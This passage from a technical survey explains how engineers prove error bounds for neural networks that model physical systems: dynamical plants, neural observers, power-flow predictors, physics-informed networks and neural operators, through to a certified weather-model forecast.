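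The Lorenz test needed 3.5 million boxes for only three variables, and it ran for a long time partly because the reference network was large. One of Vertovec and colleagues' tests needed three million regions and took 36 minutes. This approach is far from being able to handle a weather network whose input has 20 million numbers. Proofs for equations that describe a quantity at every point in space use a different method (see "Networks that solve field equations").

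### Small errors in the rate, large errors later

A certified ε bounds the error in the network's rate of change, but the network's predicted states can still drift away from the plant's. If the plant ẋ = x² and the example network both start at x = 0.25, the network reaches 0.5 after 1.39 units of time, when the plant has reached only 0.383. This gap of 0.117 is almost twice ε, and by the error-growth formula in the first section, such gaps can grow exponentially.

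The effect of an error in the predicted rate depends on the system. The water tank in these experiments follows ẋ = 1.5 − √x, where x is the water level, and settles at x = 2.25, where inflow equals outflow. The larger network for the tank has a certified bound ε of 0.007 on its rate error. At any level where the network predicts no further change, √x must therefore be within 0.007 of 1.5, which puts the level within about 0.021 of 2.25. Because the tank's level returns toward 2.25 after a deviation, a small error in the rate causes only a small error in the level, however long the prediction runs.

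Measurements can have the same effect. An observer is a program that estimates a system's full state from sensor measurements and corrects its estimates as new data arrive. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026) certified two neural observers for oscillators with known equations. Each oscillator has two state variables, and a sensor measures only the first.

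The observer keeps five internal numbers, which it updates with a linear equation and the measurements. One network defines how a state corresponds to these five numbers, and a second converts them back into a state. The first network should satisfy a differential equation. If its residual were zero, the error in the five numbers would die out completely. With a residual of at most R, the error eventually falls to R/λ or less, where λ is the rate at which the slowest of the five numbers forgets its starting value. The error of the estimated state is then at most

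L·R/λ + E.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the second network, and E is the largest error from converting a state into the five numbers and back. The researchers used α,β-CROWN to certify R, L and E.

| Oscillator | R | L | λ | E | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Duffing | 0.000513 | 235.7 | 1 | 0.0598 | 0.181 |
| Van der Pol | 0.0077 | 23 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.112 |

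For the reverse Duffing oscillator, the final bound is about 350 times the residual, mostly because L is large. Sensor noise can also raise the bound. When Berin-Costain and colleagues added noise of 1% of the peak value to measurements of the Van der Pol oscillator, the bound rose from 0.112 to 0.685.

The definition of L also has a gap. It covers only combinations of the five numbers that the first network can produce from a state, but the observer's numbers usually lie slightly outside that set. To close the gap, an engineer would have to certify L on a region that also contains these nearby points.

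### Does the real tank follow the equation?

All of these proofs compare a network with an equation, and the equation may not describe the plant accurately. Suppose a partial blockage in the water tank's outlet reduces the outflow by 10%. The true rate is then 1.5 − 0.9√x, and the level settles at 2.78 instead of 2.25. This difference of 0.53 is 25 times the certified bound of 0.021. The certificate is still correct for f, and splitting the boxes further would not reveal the problem.

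The definition that Abate and colleagues use can allow for such errors if the engineer knows how large they may be. It assumes that the plant follows f(x) plus an unknown disturbance of at most δ, and requires

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ.

The same short proof then shows that every trajectory of the disturbed plant is a trajectory of the abstraction. For tank levels up to 10, the blockage changes the rate by at most 0.1√10, or 0.316. Adding the network's error of 0.007 gives ε = 0.323. For a constant disturbance of up to this size, the certificate guarantees only that the level settles between about 1.4 and 3.3. This wide range includes the blocked tank's settled level of 2.78. A more accurate network would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of ε comes from the blockage. A smaller δ would narrow it more, but finding one requires measurements of the real tank (see "Robots and measured systems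 without exact equations").

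## Power grids: the largest error of a network that predicts power flow

The power flow equations, which grid operators solve many times a day, relate the voltages in a grid to the power that enters or leaves at each point and the current in each line. They describe a single moment, unlike the water tank's equation, which describes how the level changes over time, so a network trained to imitate them is a static model. It has no memory, and engineers don't normally feed its output back in as the next input, so a bound on a single prediction needs no formula for how errors grow.

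Splitting the inputs into boxes, as in the previous section, is impractical for most grids because the network can have 27 inputs even for a small grid. Power engineers instead turned the search for the largest error into an optimisation problem.

### From voltages to power

A bus is a point in the grid where lines, generators or consumers connect. With alternating current, the voltage at a bus swings up and down 50 or 60 times a second. Two numbers describe the swing, its size and its timing relative to a reference bus. Engineers often convert them into two coordinates, a and b, so that the size squared is a² + b². For a line without resistance between buses 1 and 2, the equations are

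power from bus 1 to bus 2 = B(b₁a₂ − a₁b₂)

current² = B²[(a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²].

The constant B measures how easily current passes through the line. Engineers state all these quantities in "per unit" (pu), as multiples of a reference value. A normal voltage is 1 pu, and 1 pu of power usually means 100 megawatts (MW) in the standard test grids. If B = 10, and buses 1 and 2 have coordinates (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), then the line carries 1 pu of power. Doubling all the voltages would quadruple the power.

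Resistance adds more terms of the same kind, and the power entering the grid at a bus is the sum over its lines. Reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering any energy on average but affects the voltages, has a similar formula. Each of these quantities therefore has the form

f(x) = Σ mⱼₖxⱼxₖ,

where x lists the coordinates of all the voltages and the numbers mⱼₖ depend on the lines.

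Operators usually have to work in the opposite direction. The operator specifies the active and reactive power at a load bus, and the active power and voltage magnitude at a generator bus (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026, *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*). A program then finds the voltages by repeatedly correcting a guess. Optimal power flow also requires finding the cheapest generator settings that serve all the loads without exceeding any limit. Engineers have trained neural networks for each of these tasks.

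### A search for the worst input

To bound the error of a network N, an engineer can ask an optimisation program for

the maximum of f(x) − N(x) over all permitted x.

This maximum is the most by which the network can underestimate the true value. Reversing the sign of the difference gives the largest overestimate. If the program stops early, it can still return an upper limit on the maximum, which is a valid but conservative error bound.

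The program needs the network as a list of constraints, and ReLU units don't fit directly because each one switches between two formulas. Engineers therefore add a binary variable β for each unit, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The example network from the previous section, N(x) = 0.5x + h with h = max(0, x − 0.5) and x between 0 and 1, has one such unit. Its constraints are

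h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 0.5, h ≤ 0.5β, h ≤ x − 0.5β.

With β = 0, the first and third force h to be 0. With β = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal x − 0.5.

To find the largest overestimate of x², the program maximizes 0.5x + h − x². It first lets β take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2h ≤ x, so the overestimate is at most x − x², which never exceeds 0.25. Next, the program tries β = 0 and β = 1 separately. Each case has a maximum of 0.0625, which is the exact answer. This procedure is called branch and bound. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ on-off combinations, but the program can discard a whole group of them when the upper limit on the group's error is below an error already found.

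### Worst cases at the edge of the training data

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used this method to compute the first proven worst cases for networks that predict optimal power flow. They used the "DC" approximation, which fixes the size of every voltage and makes the line flows linear. Only the binary variables remain difficult, and commercial software can often solve the resulting mixed-integer linear program exactly.

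The networks, trained for seven grids with 9 to 300 buses, had three layers of 50 ReLU units. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For the 118-bus grid, the average error was 0.3% of a generator's range. Among 100,000 sampled load patterns, the worst prediction exceeded a generator's limits by 149 MW, but the proven worst case was 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. For line limits, the worst sampled violation was 16 MW and the proven worst case was 511 MW.

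According to the paper's abstract, the proven worst cases are up to ten times the worst sampled ones. This fits most of the results, but the ratio was 33 for the 118-bus line limits and 38 for one grid's distance from the cheapest generator settings. For the 57-bus grid, the calculation also proved that no permitted load pattern leads to a prediction that overloads a line.

The worst load patterns were at the edges of the permitted range. Random sampling rarely produces such patterns in a large grid, because high and low loads tend to cancel. If 99 loads of equal size vary independently between 60% and 100% of their maximum, the total stays between 75% and 85% of its maximum in all but one or two of every 100,000 samples. But on a very cold evening, most loads may be near their maximum at the same time.

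Venzke and colleagues then kept the same networks but narrowed the permitted range of loads to 68–92% of the maximum. On the three grids they tested, every worst case fell below a fifth of its original value. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in use. They did not test this by retraining a network, and it may not always be possible, because the optimal power flow problem often had no solution above 100% of the maximum load. In those cases there would be no correct answer to train on.

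### Why the full equations are harder

The full AC equations contain products of voltages. Maximising a function with such products is difficult even without a neural network, because the function can have many separate peaks and the program has to prove that no other peak is higher than the one it found. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload for a 39-bus grid, which did not finish in five hours.

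They studied the simplest of the tasks, in which a network receives the voltages and predicts the powers, squared voltages and squared currents. Engineers can already calculate these directly, but the equations are quadratic. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, which are easier to include in a program that decides, for example, which power stations to run. The input class contains all voltages within set limits for which the network's predictions also stay within the grid's limits, with loads up to 50% above or below normal. This suits a program that uses the network to choose an operating point, because the program rejects any point whose predicted values break a limit.

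The researchers solve an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large as that of the exact problem. They replace every product xⱼxₖ with a new variable Xⱼₖ, which makes the quadratic formula linear. Requiring the new variables to equal the products would keep the problem hard, so they require only that the matrix of these variables be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that every true table of products satisfies. They treat the binary variables the same way. The result is a semidefinite program, in which any local maximum is also the global maximum.

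On its own this relaxation is far too loose. In the small example, let X stand for x². The weaker condition requires X to be at least x² but sets no upper limit, so the largest value of X − N(x) is infinite. To tighten it, the researchers multiply pairs of known constraints, which gives new constraints called Sherali–Adams cuts. If E stands for xh, two of these cuts are:

- x ≥ 0 times h − x + 0.5 ≥ 0, which gives E − X + 0.5x ≥ 0.
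- h ≥ 0 times 1 − x ≥ 0, which gives h − E ≥ 0.

Adding them gives X ≤ 0.5x + h = N(x), so the network never underestimates x². Two cuts have reduced the bound from infinity to 0, the exact answer.

A real grid has far more possible cuts. One problem for the 14-bus grid had 398 constraints and therefore 158,404 (398²) products. The researchers start with a few cuts, solve the problem, find the cuts that the solution violates most, add those and solve again. In one run, adding eight cuts in each of four rounds was enough to satisfy about 2,500 others. The bound never rises from one round to the next, and it is valid after every round, so the engineer can stop after any round.

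### Tighter than Gurobi, but tight enough?

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared their method with Gurobi, a leading commercial optimisation program, which ran on the exact problem for the same amount of time. They bounded the error in the active and reactive power at five buses in each grid. The ratios below are Gurobi's bound divided by theirs, so a ratio above 1 means their bound was tighter.

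| Buses | Inputs | ReLU units | Mean ratio, active power | Mean ratio, reactive power | Mean time, active power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 25 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 12 s |
| 57 | 113 | 50 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 min |
| 118 | 235 | 75 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 13 min |
| 200 | 399 | 100 | 949 | 273 | 38 min |

Gurobi did better in some cases. At one bus in the 57-bus grid, its bound for active power was less than a third of the other method's, and its results for reactive power in the 118-bus grid were slightly better on average. It was also almost 100 times faster at finding the largest overestimate of a squared voltage. That problem subtracts the quadratic term, as in 0.5x + h − x², so the objective has only one peak with the binary variables fixed.

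Gurobi may have made so little progress in 38 minutes that its own bound was almost useless, so the ratio of 949 does not show that the bound for the 200-bus grid is small. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis leave open whether any of their bounds are small enough for use, because that depends on the training and on the application. They also bounded only a few outputs. The 200-bus network has 1,090 outputs, and bounding each from above and below, at 38 minutes per bound, would take about 58 days on one machine.

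The semidefinite programs were also hard to solve numerically. The researchers had to loosen the solver's tolerances to 10⁻⁶ to keep it from stalling, and it still had trouble converging in some tests. They expect much larger grids to need a different relaxation.

### Training against the worst case

In the same paper, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis gave three reasons for not using fast verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. The verifiers often could not settle questions involving quadratic equations, worked best for tiny changes around one input, and answered yes or no instead of returning the largest error. Researchers have since addressed much of this. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) applied α,β-CROWN to the DC approximation. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended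 α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search to other nonlinear functions and tested it on AC optimal power flow.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use these tools to change the networks. During training, they use bound propagation to compute an upper limit on how far the predictions can violate the grid's limits for any load between 60% and 100% of normal, and they add this upper limit to the loss. Unlike an ordinary penalty, which depends only on the training examples, this one covers every load in that range. They handle products of two variables in the same way, by multiplying pairs of constraints. After training, they use α,β-CROWN to check whether the violation can exceed a given value, then raise or lower that value and check again until they have narrowed down the largest possible violation or run out of time.

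One of their designs predicts every voltage from the loads and calculates everything else with the power flow formulas. The table gives its largest violations on a 793-bus grid, in per unit.

| Limit | Worst of 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Worst of 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
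| Line flow | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.3 | 2.12 |
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |

The proven bounds fell sharply, while the worst violations in the tests stayed about the same or rose, so much of the improvement may come from networks that are easier to verify rather than from better predictions. A bound of 53 on the voltage means only that the true worst case lies between 0.01 and 53. Even with the penalty, the bounds for this design remained large when the researchers narrowed the range of loads almost to a single pattern, which suggests that the bounds are still loose.

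On the 57-bus grid, the penalty reduced the bound for line flow from 10.96 to exactly 0, which proves that the predicted voltages never overload a line. The 793-bus result is much weaker. Its possible voltage violation of 0.35 pu is very large, since grids usually keep voltages within a few percent of 1 pu. Giraud and colleagues accept that this violation may have to fall further before operators can use such a network. They are less worried about the generators, because an operator can cut a predicted setting back to its limit.

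### A permitted state that the grid may not reach

A proof that the predictions respect the grid's limits doesn't bound their error. The predicted voltages imply a certain power at every bus, and at a bus with only consumers, that power should equal the actual load. On the 793-bus grid, the match for individual active loads averaged 89.5% with ordinary training and 84.9% with the penalty. The proven bounds don't cover this mismatch, so a prediction can satisfy every limit even though the grid, with its actual loads, would settle at voltages that violate one.

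The mismatch can be large even when the voltages are nearly right. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a short line with B = 5,000, in which a voltage error of 0.01 pu causes a current error of 50 pu. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) reports that small voltage errors also caused large violations of the power balance in four networks with different designs.

Alternatively, the network can predict only the generator settings and pass them to a conventional power flow program. *GridSFM* (2026), a large model for AC optimal power flow, works this way and repeats the correction until the mismatch at every bus is at most 10⁻⁵ pu. This ensures that the powers balance, but it is slower. In Giraud and colleagues' tests on 793 buses, a network followed by a power flow program was 140 times faster than solving the full problem, while a network that predicted all the voltages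 was 60,000 times faster. The proofs also cover less, because bound propagation can't pass through a program that iterates until it converges. For this design, Giraud and colleagues could bound the generators' active power and voltages, but not the line flows.

### Searching for errors in larger networks

When a network is too complicated for a proof, an engineer can still search for inputs that cause large errors. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) did this for a network with 7.5 million weights that predicts power flow in a 14-bus grid. Parker used an optimisation program to maximise the difference between the network's output and the true solution, and found errors of up to 3.7 pu in reactive power and 0.08 pu in voltage.

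In one case, changing a single generator's voltage by 0.04 pu from a training example made the network predict at least 0.94 pu, the lowest permitted voltage, at another bus where the true voltage was no higher than 0.90 pu. Many of the inputs that caused such errors had generator voltages close to their lower limit, so the edge of the permitted range was again a weak point. Parker suggests adding more training data there.

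This search finds a local maximum of the error and can miss a larger one elsewhere, so it gives a lower bound on the largest error, whereas a proof gives an upper bound. Parker also held all the loads fixed and expects varying them to reveal larger errors.

Another way to study larger networks is to shrink the input class. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included 69 problems on AC optimal power flow networks with up to 680,000 weights. The task is to prove that the network's predictions never break the grid's limits or the power balance by more than a set tolerance. Each problem allows only limited changes around one load pattern that is known to have a solution, so a proof gives little information about the rest of the load range.

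### When a line fails

All the proofs above assume the grid's layout stays the same. If a line fails, the numbers mⱼₖ change, and a bound for the old layout no longer applies. Operators have to prepare for the failure of any single line, which could mean training and certifying a separate network for each possible failure.

Rahman and colleagues avoid this by treating a missing line as a change in the power at its two ends. The size of the change depends on the unknown voltages, so they start with a guess. They give the adjusted powers to a network trained on the intact grid, then use its predicted voltages to adjust the powers again. This feeds the network's errors back into its input. To show that the process converges, they use semidefinite programs to certify that each round multiplies the distance between any two voltage estimates by at most L, a fixed number below 1. On a 118-bus grid,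 this condition held for every line failure they tested.

The certificate shows that the process converges, but not that it converges to the correct voltages. If the network's error on the intact grid were at most ε for all the adjusted powers, the final error would be at most ε/(1 − L), or 2ε when L = 0.5. Rahman and colleagues tested the accuracy of the final voltages on examples but did not certify a bound ε on the network's error.

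## Networks that solve field equations

The temperature in a metal plate, the air flow around a wing and the electric potential around a charge are fields, which have a value at every point of a region, whereas the state of a power grid is a list of two numbers for each bus. Partial differential equations describe fields by linking their rates of change in space and time. To pick out one solution, engineers also need boundary conditions, which set the field's values or slopes at the edge of the region. If the field changes over time, they also need an initial condition, which gives its values at the start.

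The networks in this section predict the solution itself. The exact solution is usually unknown, so engineers can't calculate the correct output and compare it with the network's, as they could in most of the earlier proofs. They can still calculate the residual, which requires only the network's field, its derivatives and the equation. To certify the network, they prove a limit on the residual at every point, then multiply that limit by a stability constant, the most error each unit of residual can cause.

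### One solution or many

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time and returns the field's value there. The training loss includes the squared residual of the field equation at chosen points, called collocation points, and the errors in the initial and boundary values. Training requires no solved examples. A PINN usually solves only one problem, so a new initial condition requires new training.

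A neural operator takes a whole function, such as the heat supplied at each point of a plate, and returns the whole solution. Engineers train it on many pairs of inputs and solutions and can then apply it to new inputs without retraining.

Both can be much faster than conventional solvers. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an equation for the spread of pollutants in groundwater, which a conventional solver took about 60 seconds to solve and a PINN took 0.0027 seconds.

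### From residual to error

In *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) derived an error bound for PINNs that solve ordinary differential equations, which involve time but not space. The bound is the growth formula from the first section, where ε is now the limit on the residual and L is the Lipschitz constant of the known equation instead of the network's. For linear equations, they replace L in the exponent with the rate at which disturbances grow, which is negative if they die out. One of their test equations is ẋ = −2x, for which L is 2 and the growth rate is −2. With a residual of at most 0.01 and no starting error, the growth formula gives a bound of 110 at T = 5, and the version for linear equations gives 0.005.

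In a second paper of the same year, also called *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) extended the bound to linear partial differential equations. The extended bound has separate terms for the initial error, the accumulated residual and the boundary error. The boundary term relies on input-to-state stability, the property that Bonassi's group required of the pH network. For example, in a rod of length 1 with a heat diffusivity of 0.1 and both ends held at a fixed temperature, temperature differences die out at a rate of at least 0.1π², or about 0.99. If the initial and boundary values are exact, a residual of at most 0.01 causes a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.01, however long the prediction runs.

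Engineers can't work out such rates by hand for complicated shapes. In *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2025) approximate the rates with standard numerical grids and test the result on slow, viscous flow around a cylinder. Their proof concerns the limit of ever finer grids, so the constants from any single grid are only approximations, and a constant that is too small makes the bound invalid. In their first paper, they warned that estimating L from too few collocation points carries the same risk.

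### Residuals between the test points

The residual limit also has to hold everywhere, including between the collocation points. Eiras and colleagues developed ∂-CROWN to prove such limits. It extends CROWN, a bound propagation method, from a network's output to its derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivative of a network is a product of the slopes of its layers. ∂-CROWN encloses these slopes and their products between linear functions, then combines these into limits on the residual. Where the limits are much looser than the largest residual found by sampling, it splits the region and repeats the calculation.

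They call a PINN correct if its initial values, boundary values and residual are each within a stated tolerance at every point. Checking the residual took by far the most work. The table gives the squared residuals of four trained PINNs.

| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of 1,000,000 samples | Certified limit | Time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (viscous flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 |
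| Schrödinger (quantum systems) | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 |
| Allen–Cahn (separating alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 |

The groundwater network's residual looked excellent in 10,000 samples, but the largest residual in a million samples was about 140 times as large, and its square almost 20,000 times as large. The certified limit on the squared residual is only 1% above the largest sampled value, so the residual can't be much larger at any other point. The time certification takes is a serious drawback, even though Eiras and colleagues used only a laptop, because each network has just two inputs, position and time.

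∂-CROWN does not convert the residual into an error. For the Burgers equation, Eiras and colleagues compared the two on networks saved at different stages of training and found that they tended to fall together. But the Allen–Cahn network had an average error of only 0.008 despite its large maximum residual, so the residual alone is a poor guide to the error.

### Trapping the true solution

*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids the conversion by training two further networks that bound the true solution from above and below. For an equation u̇ = f(t, u), the upper function must start at or above the true starting value, and its rate of change must always be at least f evaluated at its own value. The true solution can't cross it from below, because the two would have the same value at the crossing, so the upper function would be rising at least as fast as the true solution.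 The lower function satisfies the same conditions with the inequalities reversed.

The researchers first train an ordinary PINN. Two further networks then learn how far above and below its prediction the limits should lie, with an output layer that keeps each distance below a chosen tolerance. To check the inequalities, they divide the time span into 100 intervals and compute the range of each residual over each interval. They round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the proof also covers the computer's rounding errors. If the result is unclear, they halve the interval and try again. The check usually takes a few seconds.

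One test used the logistic equation u̇ = u(1 − u/2), which describes a population that grows from 0.5 towards 2, over 10 units of time. With a tolerance of 1/64, or about 0.016, at least 98% of the training runs passed the check after 300 rounds. With 1/128, 13–25% passed, and with 1/256, none did. The growth formula would do far worse here because, with L = 1, it multiplies the residual by about 22,000, so certifying an error of 0.016 would require a residual below 0.0000007. The trapping functions account for the way solutions move closer together once the population is above 1, while the Lipschitz constant does not.

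The method also works for a solution that becomes infinite. If u̇ = t² + u² and u starts at 0, the check proves that u is finite up to t = 1.9375 and is at least 14.893 there. After that, u grows at least as fast as the solution of u̇ = u² that starts from 14.893, which becomes infinite after 1/14.893, or about 0.067, units of time. The true solution therefore becomes infinite between t = 1.9375 and t = 2.005.

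Tanaka and Yatabe tested only ordinary differential equations with a single variable. Extending the method to fields would mean checking the inequalities at every position as well as every moment.

### What happens between grid points

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) certifies the residuals of Fourier neural operators, a widely used type of neural operator. Each layer splits its input function into waves of different frequencies, multiplies each low-frequency wave by a learned number and drops the high frequencies. This is equivalent to computing a weighted average of the function around every point. The layer then adds a linear function of the value at that point and applies an activation function such as tanh or ReLU.

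In theory, the input is a complete function. In practice, the program receives its values on a grid, and an ordinary verifier checks only the calculation on those values. Hsiang and colleagues show what this can miss. Take the input sin(2πx) on an interval of length 1, with eight evenly spaced grid points, and add

r(x) = 0.1(1 − cos(16πx)).

The added function r is 0 at every grid point and rises to 0.2 between them. Suppose the operator keeps the average of its input, halves the wave with one period and removes all other waves, so it turns sin(2πx) into 0.5·sin(2πx). Since the average of r is 0.1, adding r raises the output by 0.1 everywhere, including at the grid points. But sin(2πx) and sin(2πx) + r have the same values at the eight grid points, so the verifier treats them as the same input and reports no difference in the output.

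The verifier's result is correct for the program, which would return the same output for both inputs on that grid, but wrong for the operator on complete functions. This error matters because a physical field also has values between grid points. Conversely, a certificate for the operator doesn't necessarily cover a program that runs on a coarse grid, because the two can give different outputs.

### Passing functions through the layers

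To cover the whole interval, Hsiang and colleagues carry an upper and a lower function through the network instead of two numbers. They divide the interval into cells and, for each cell, store limits on the function's value at the left end and on its slope throughout the cell. If the value at the left end is at most 2 and the slope is between −3 and 3, the function can't exceed 2.03 anywhere in a cell of width 0.01.

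The activation functions act on each point separately, so ordinary bound propagation works for them. The weighted averages are integrals, and the upper bound on each integral uses the upper function where the weight is positive and the lower function where it is negative. The program also has to replace each integral with a sum, and a sound method must allow for the difference.

For functions with corners, such as the output of a ReLU layer, the researchers evaluate the function at two points in each cell and average the results. The average distance from a point in the cell to the nearest of these two is 0.128 cell widths. On an interval of length 1 with Q cells and a slope of at most M, the integral therefore differs from the sum by at most

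0.128·M/Q.

The function r from the example has a slope of at most 5.03. With eight cells, the sum is 0.076 and the allowance is 0.080, so the average of r lies between −0.004 and 0.156. This wide range contains the correct value of 0.1. With 1,000 cells, the range is 0.0994 to 0.1006. The calculation requires a limit on the slope, which can't be determined from eight measured values. For smooth functions, the researchers use more points per cell, and each extra point makes the error limit 16 times smaller.

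These allowances don't include rounding errors, so Hsiang and colleagues' certificates assume exact arithmetic and are less strict in this respect than those of Tanaka and Yatabe. A program called Arb accounts for rounding errors, but it does not run on graphics processors. Hsiang and colleagues' method finished one two-dimensional problem in 25 seconds, and they estimated that Arb would take five to six days.

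The same method can bound how much the network's output changes when its input changes. Hsiang and colleagues allowed every value of the input function to change by up to 0.001. Across four problems, their best certified range for the output was 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the largest variation they could find by searching. The certificate covers the network's sensitivity but not its accuracy, because a network can respond smoothly to changes in its input and still return the wrong solution.

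### The Poisson equation

To compare the network's output with the true solution, the researchers fix one input function and certify the residual at every position. The simplest case is the Poisson equation on an interval of length 1,

−u″ = a, with u = 0 at both ends.

Here a might be the density of electric charge and u the potential it produces. The test input was a = sin(2πx) + 0.5·cos(4πx). With 33.6 million cells, the program took 29 seconds to prove that the residual never exceeds 0.1105. The prediction should be 0 at both ends, and it is off by at most 0.0024 there.

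Let e be the error of the prediction and r its residual. Subtracting the true equation from the network's gives −e″ = r. Now consider the function

w(x) = 0.0024 + 0.1105·x(1 − x)/2 − e(x).

Its second derivative is r − 0.1105, which is never positive, so its graph never bends upwards. Such a graph lies on or above the straight line between its ends. At both ends w is at least 0, because e is at most 0.0024 there, so w is at least 0 everywhere. The same argument applies to −e. Since x(1 − x)/2 is largest in the middle, where it equals 1/8,

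error ≤ 0.1105/8 + 0.0024 = 0.0162.

The stability constant for the residual is thus 1/8. The prediction differs from the equation's exact solution by at most 0.0031, so the bound is valid but about five times too large. The constant 1/8 allows for a residual that has its full size and the same sign along the whole interval. If the residual is positive in one half and negative in the other, its effects partly cancel. For example, a residual of 0.1105·sin(2πx) causes an error of only 0.0028.

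For this input, the potential is never larger than about 0.032, so the certificate's bound of 0.0162 allows an error of about half the largest value. The network was also not very accurate, with an average relative error of 58% on 200 inputs held back for testing.

Each certificate covers every position but only one input function, so a planner that tries 1,000 inputs would need 1,000 certificates. The calculation also requires the network's weights. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) instead bounds the error of each prediction from the output alone (see "An electrode in heart tissue: checking each prediction").

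### When the conversion fails

Hsiang and colleagues certified solution errors for four problems. The figures are all root mean squares for the Burgers equation and maximum values for the other three.

| Equation | Certified residual | Certified error bound | Error against a reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.1105 | 0.0162 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.935 | 0.372 | 0.0049 |
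| Helmholtz | 0.283 | 18.03 | 0.0007 |
| Burgers | 0.270 | 1.02 | 0.0024 |

In every case, the program had bounded the residual tightly, and nearly all the looseness came from the conversion. The two-dimensional Poisson bound is about seven times the solution's largest value, 0.051. A prediction of 0 everywhere would be much less accurate than the network's but would receive a better bound. Its boundary values would be exact and its residual would equal the input, which is at most 1.125, so the same formula would give 1.125/8, or 0.14.

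The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, describes waves that vibrate at a fixed frequency. Such a system responds strongly when driven at one of its natural frequencies, which is called resonance. The researchers chose κ² = (8π)² − 0.02 to put the equation very close to resonance. If the residual is a wave with n periods, the error is the same wave divided by (2πn)² − κ². For n = 4 the divisor is 0.02, so the error is 50 times the residual. The stability constant must hold for residuals of any shape, and it is about 64. Multiplying 0.283 by 64 gives a bound of about 18, roughly 26,000 times the error the researchers found.

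The network's residual must have almost no component at the resonant frequency, since even a small one would have caused a much larger error. For any other number of periods, the divisor is at least 276 in absolute value. The root-mean-square residual is at most 0.118, so without the four-period wave, the root-mean-square error would be at most 0.0004, close to the 0.0003 found by comparison. An engineer could therefore try to certify the size of that wave separately, since it is an integral and certified integration can bound it. Hsiang and colleagues instead apply one constant to the whole residual, so their bound allows for the possibility that all of it is resonant.

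For the Burgers equation, errors can grow over time, and the certified growth factor reaches about 105 by the end of the prediction. The researchers computed this factor from the predicted flow and included the viscosity, which damps errors. A cruder estimate that ignored viscosity would have been larger.

### A forecast that breaks down

Conversion is hopeless for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in a field:

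∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + 0.01·∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0.

Hsiang and colleagues' formula allows errors to grow exponentially at a rate of at least 25 per unit of time. Over 0.8 units, that is a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million. Very small ripples with a certain spacing do grow at about this rate until the nonlinear term stops them, so the formula isn't merely pessimistic.

The researchers therefore certified only the residual. They trained a neural operator to advance the field by 0.1 units of time, fed its output back in 25 times and bounded the residual at each step. The residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 between steps 9 and 11. The upper and lower bounds on the largest residual differed by less than 4%, so the jump occurred because the network's field had stopped satisfying the equation, not because the bounds were loose.

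The field's values still looked moderate at that point, because a sharp ripple affects the fourth derivative far more than the value. A ripple of 0.1·sin(100x) changes the field by at most 0.1, but it changes the last term of the equation by up to 0.01 × 0.1 × 100⁴ = 100,000. An engineer who checked only the size of the predictions might have missed the failure. Calculating the residual at ordinary sample points would probably have revealed it too, since one bad point is enough to show that a prediction is wrong. The proof matters more for the early steps, where it rules out a large residual between the samples. Hsiang and colleagues describe those steps as physically consistent, but this is too favorable. None of the equation's three spatial terms is larger than 1 in the starting field, so a residual of several units would not be small by comparison.

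### The hottest point in a forecast for California

The largest network that Hsiang and colleagues certified is a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, a neural operator adapted to the sphere. It takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts 73 variables six hours ahead. They fixed the input to the ERA5 data for one moment on 15 July 2023 and asked how high the network's 5 p.m. temperature forecast could be anywhere in a latitude-longitude rectangle containing California and Nevada, including between grid points.

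They proved that the forecast never exceeds 47.240 °C there. The certified interval is only 0.04 °C wide, and the highest forecast among the sampled points was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor, more than half of the forecast's six-hour lead time.

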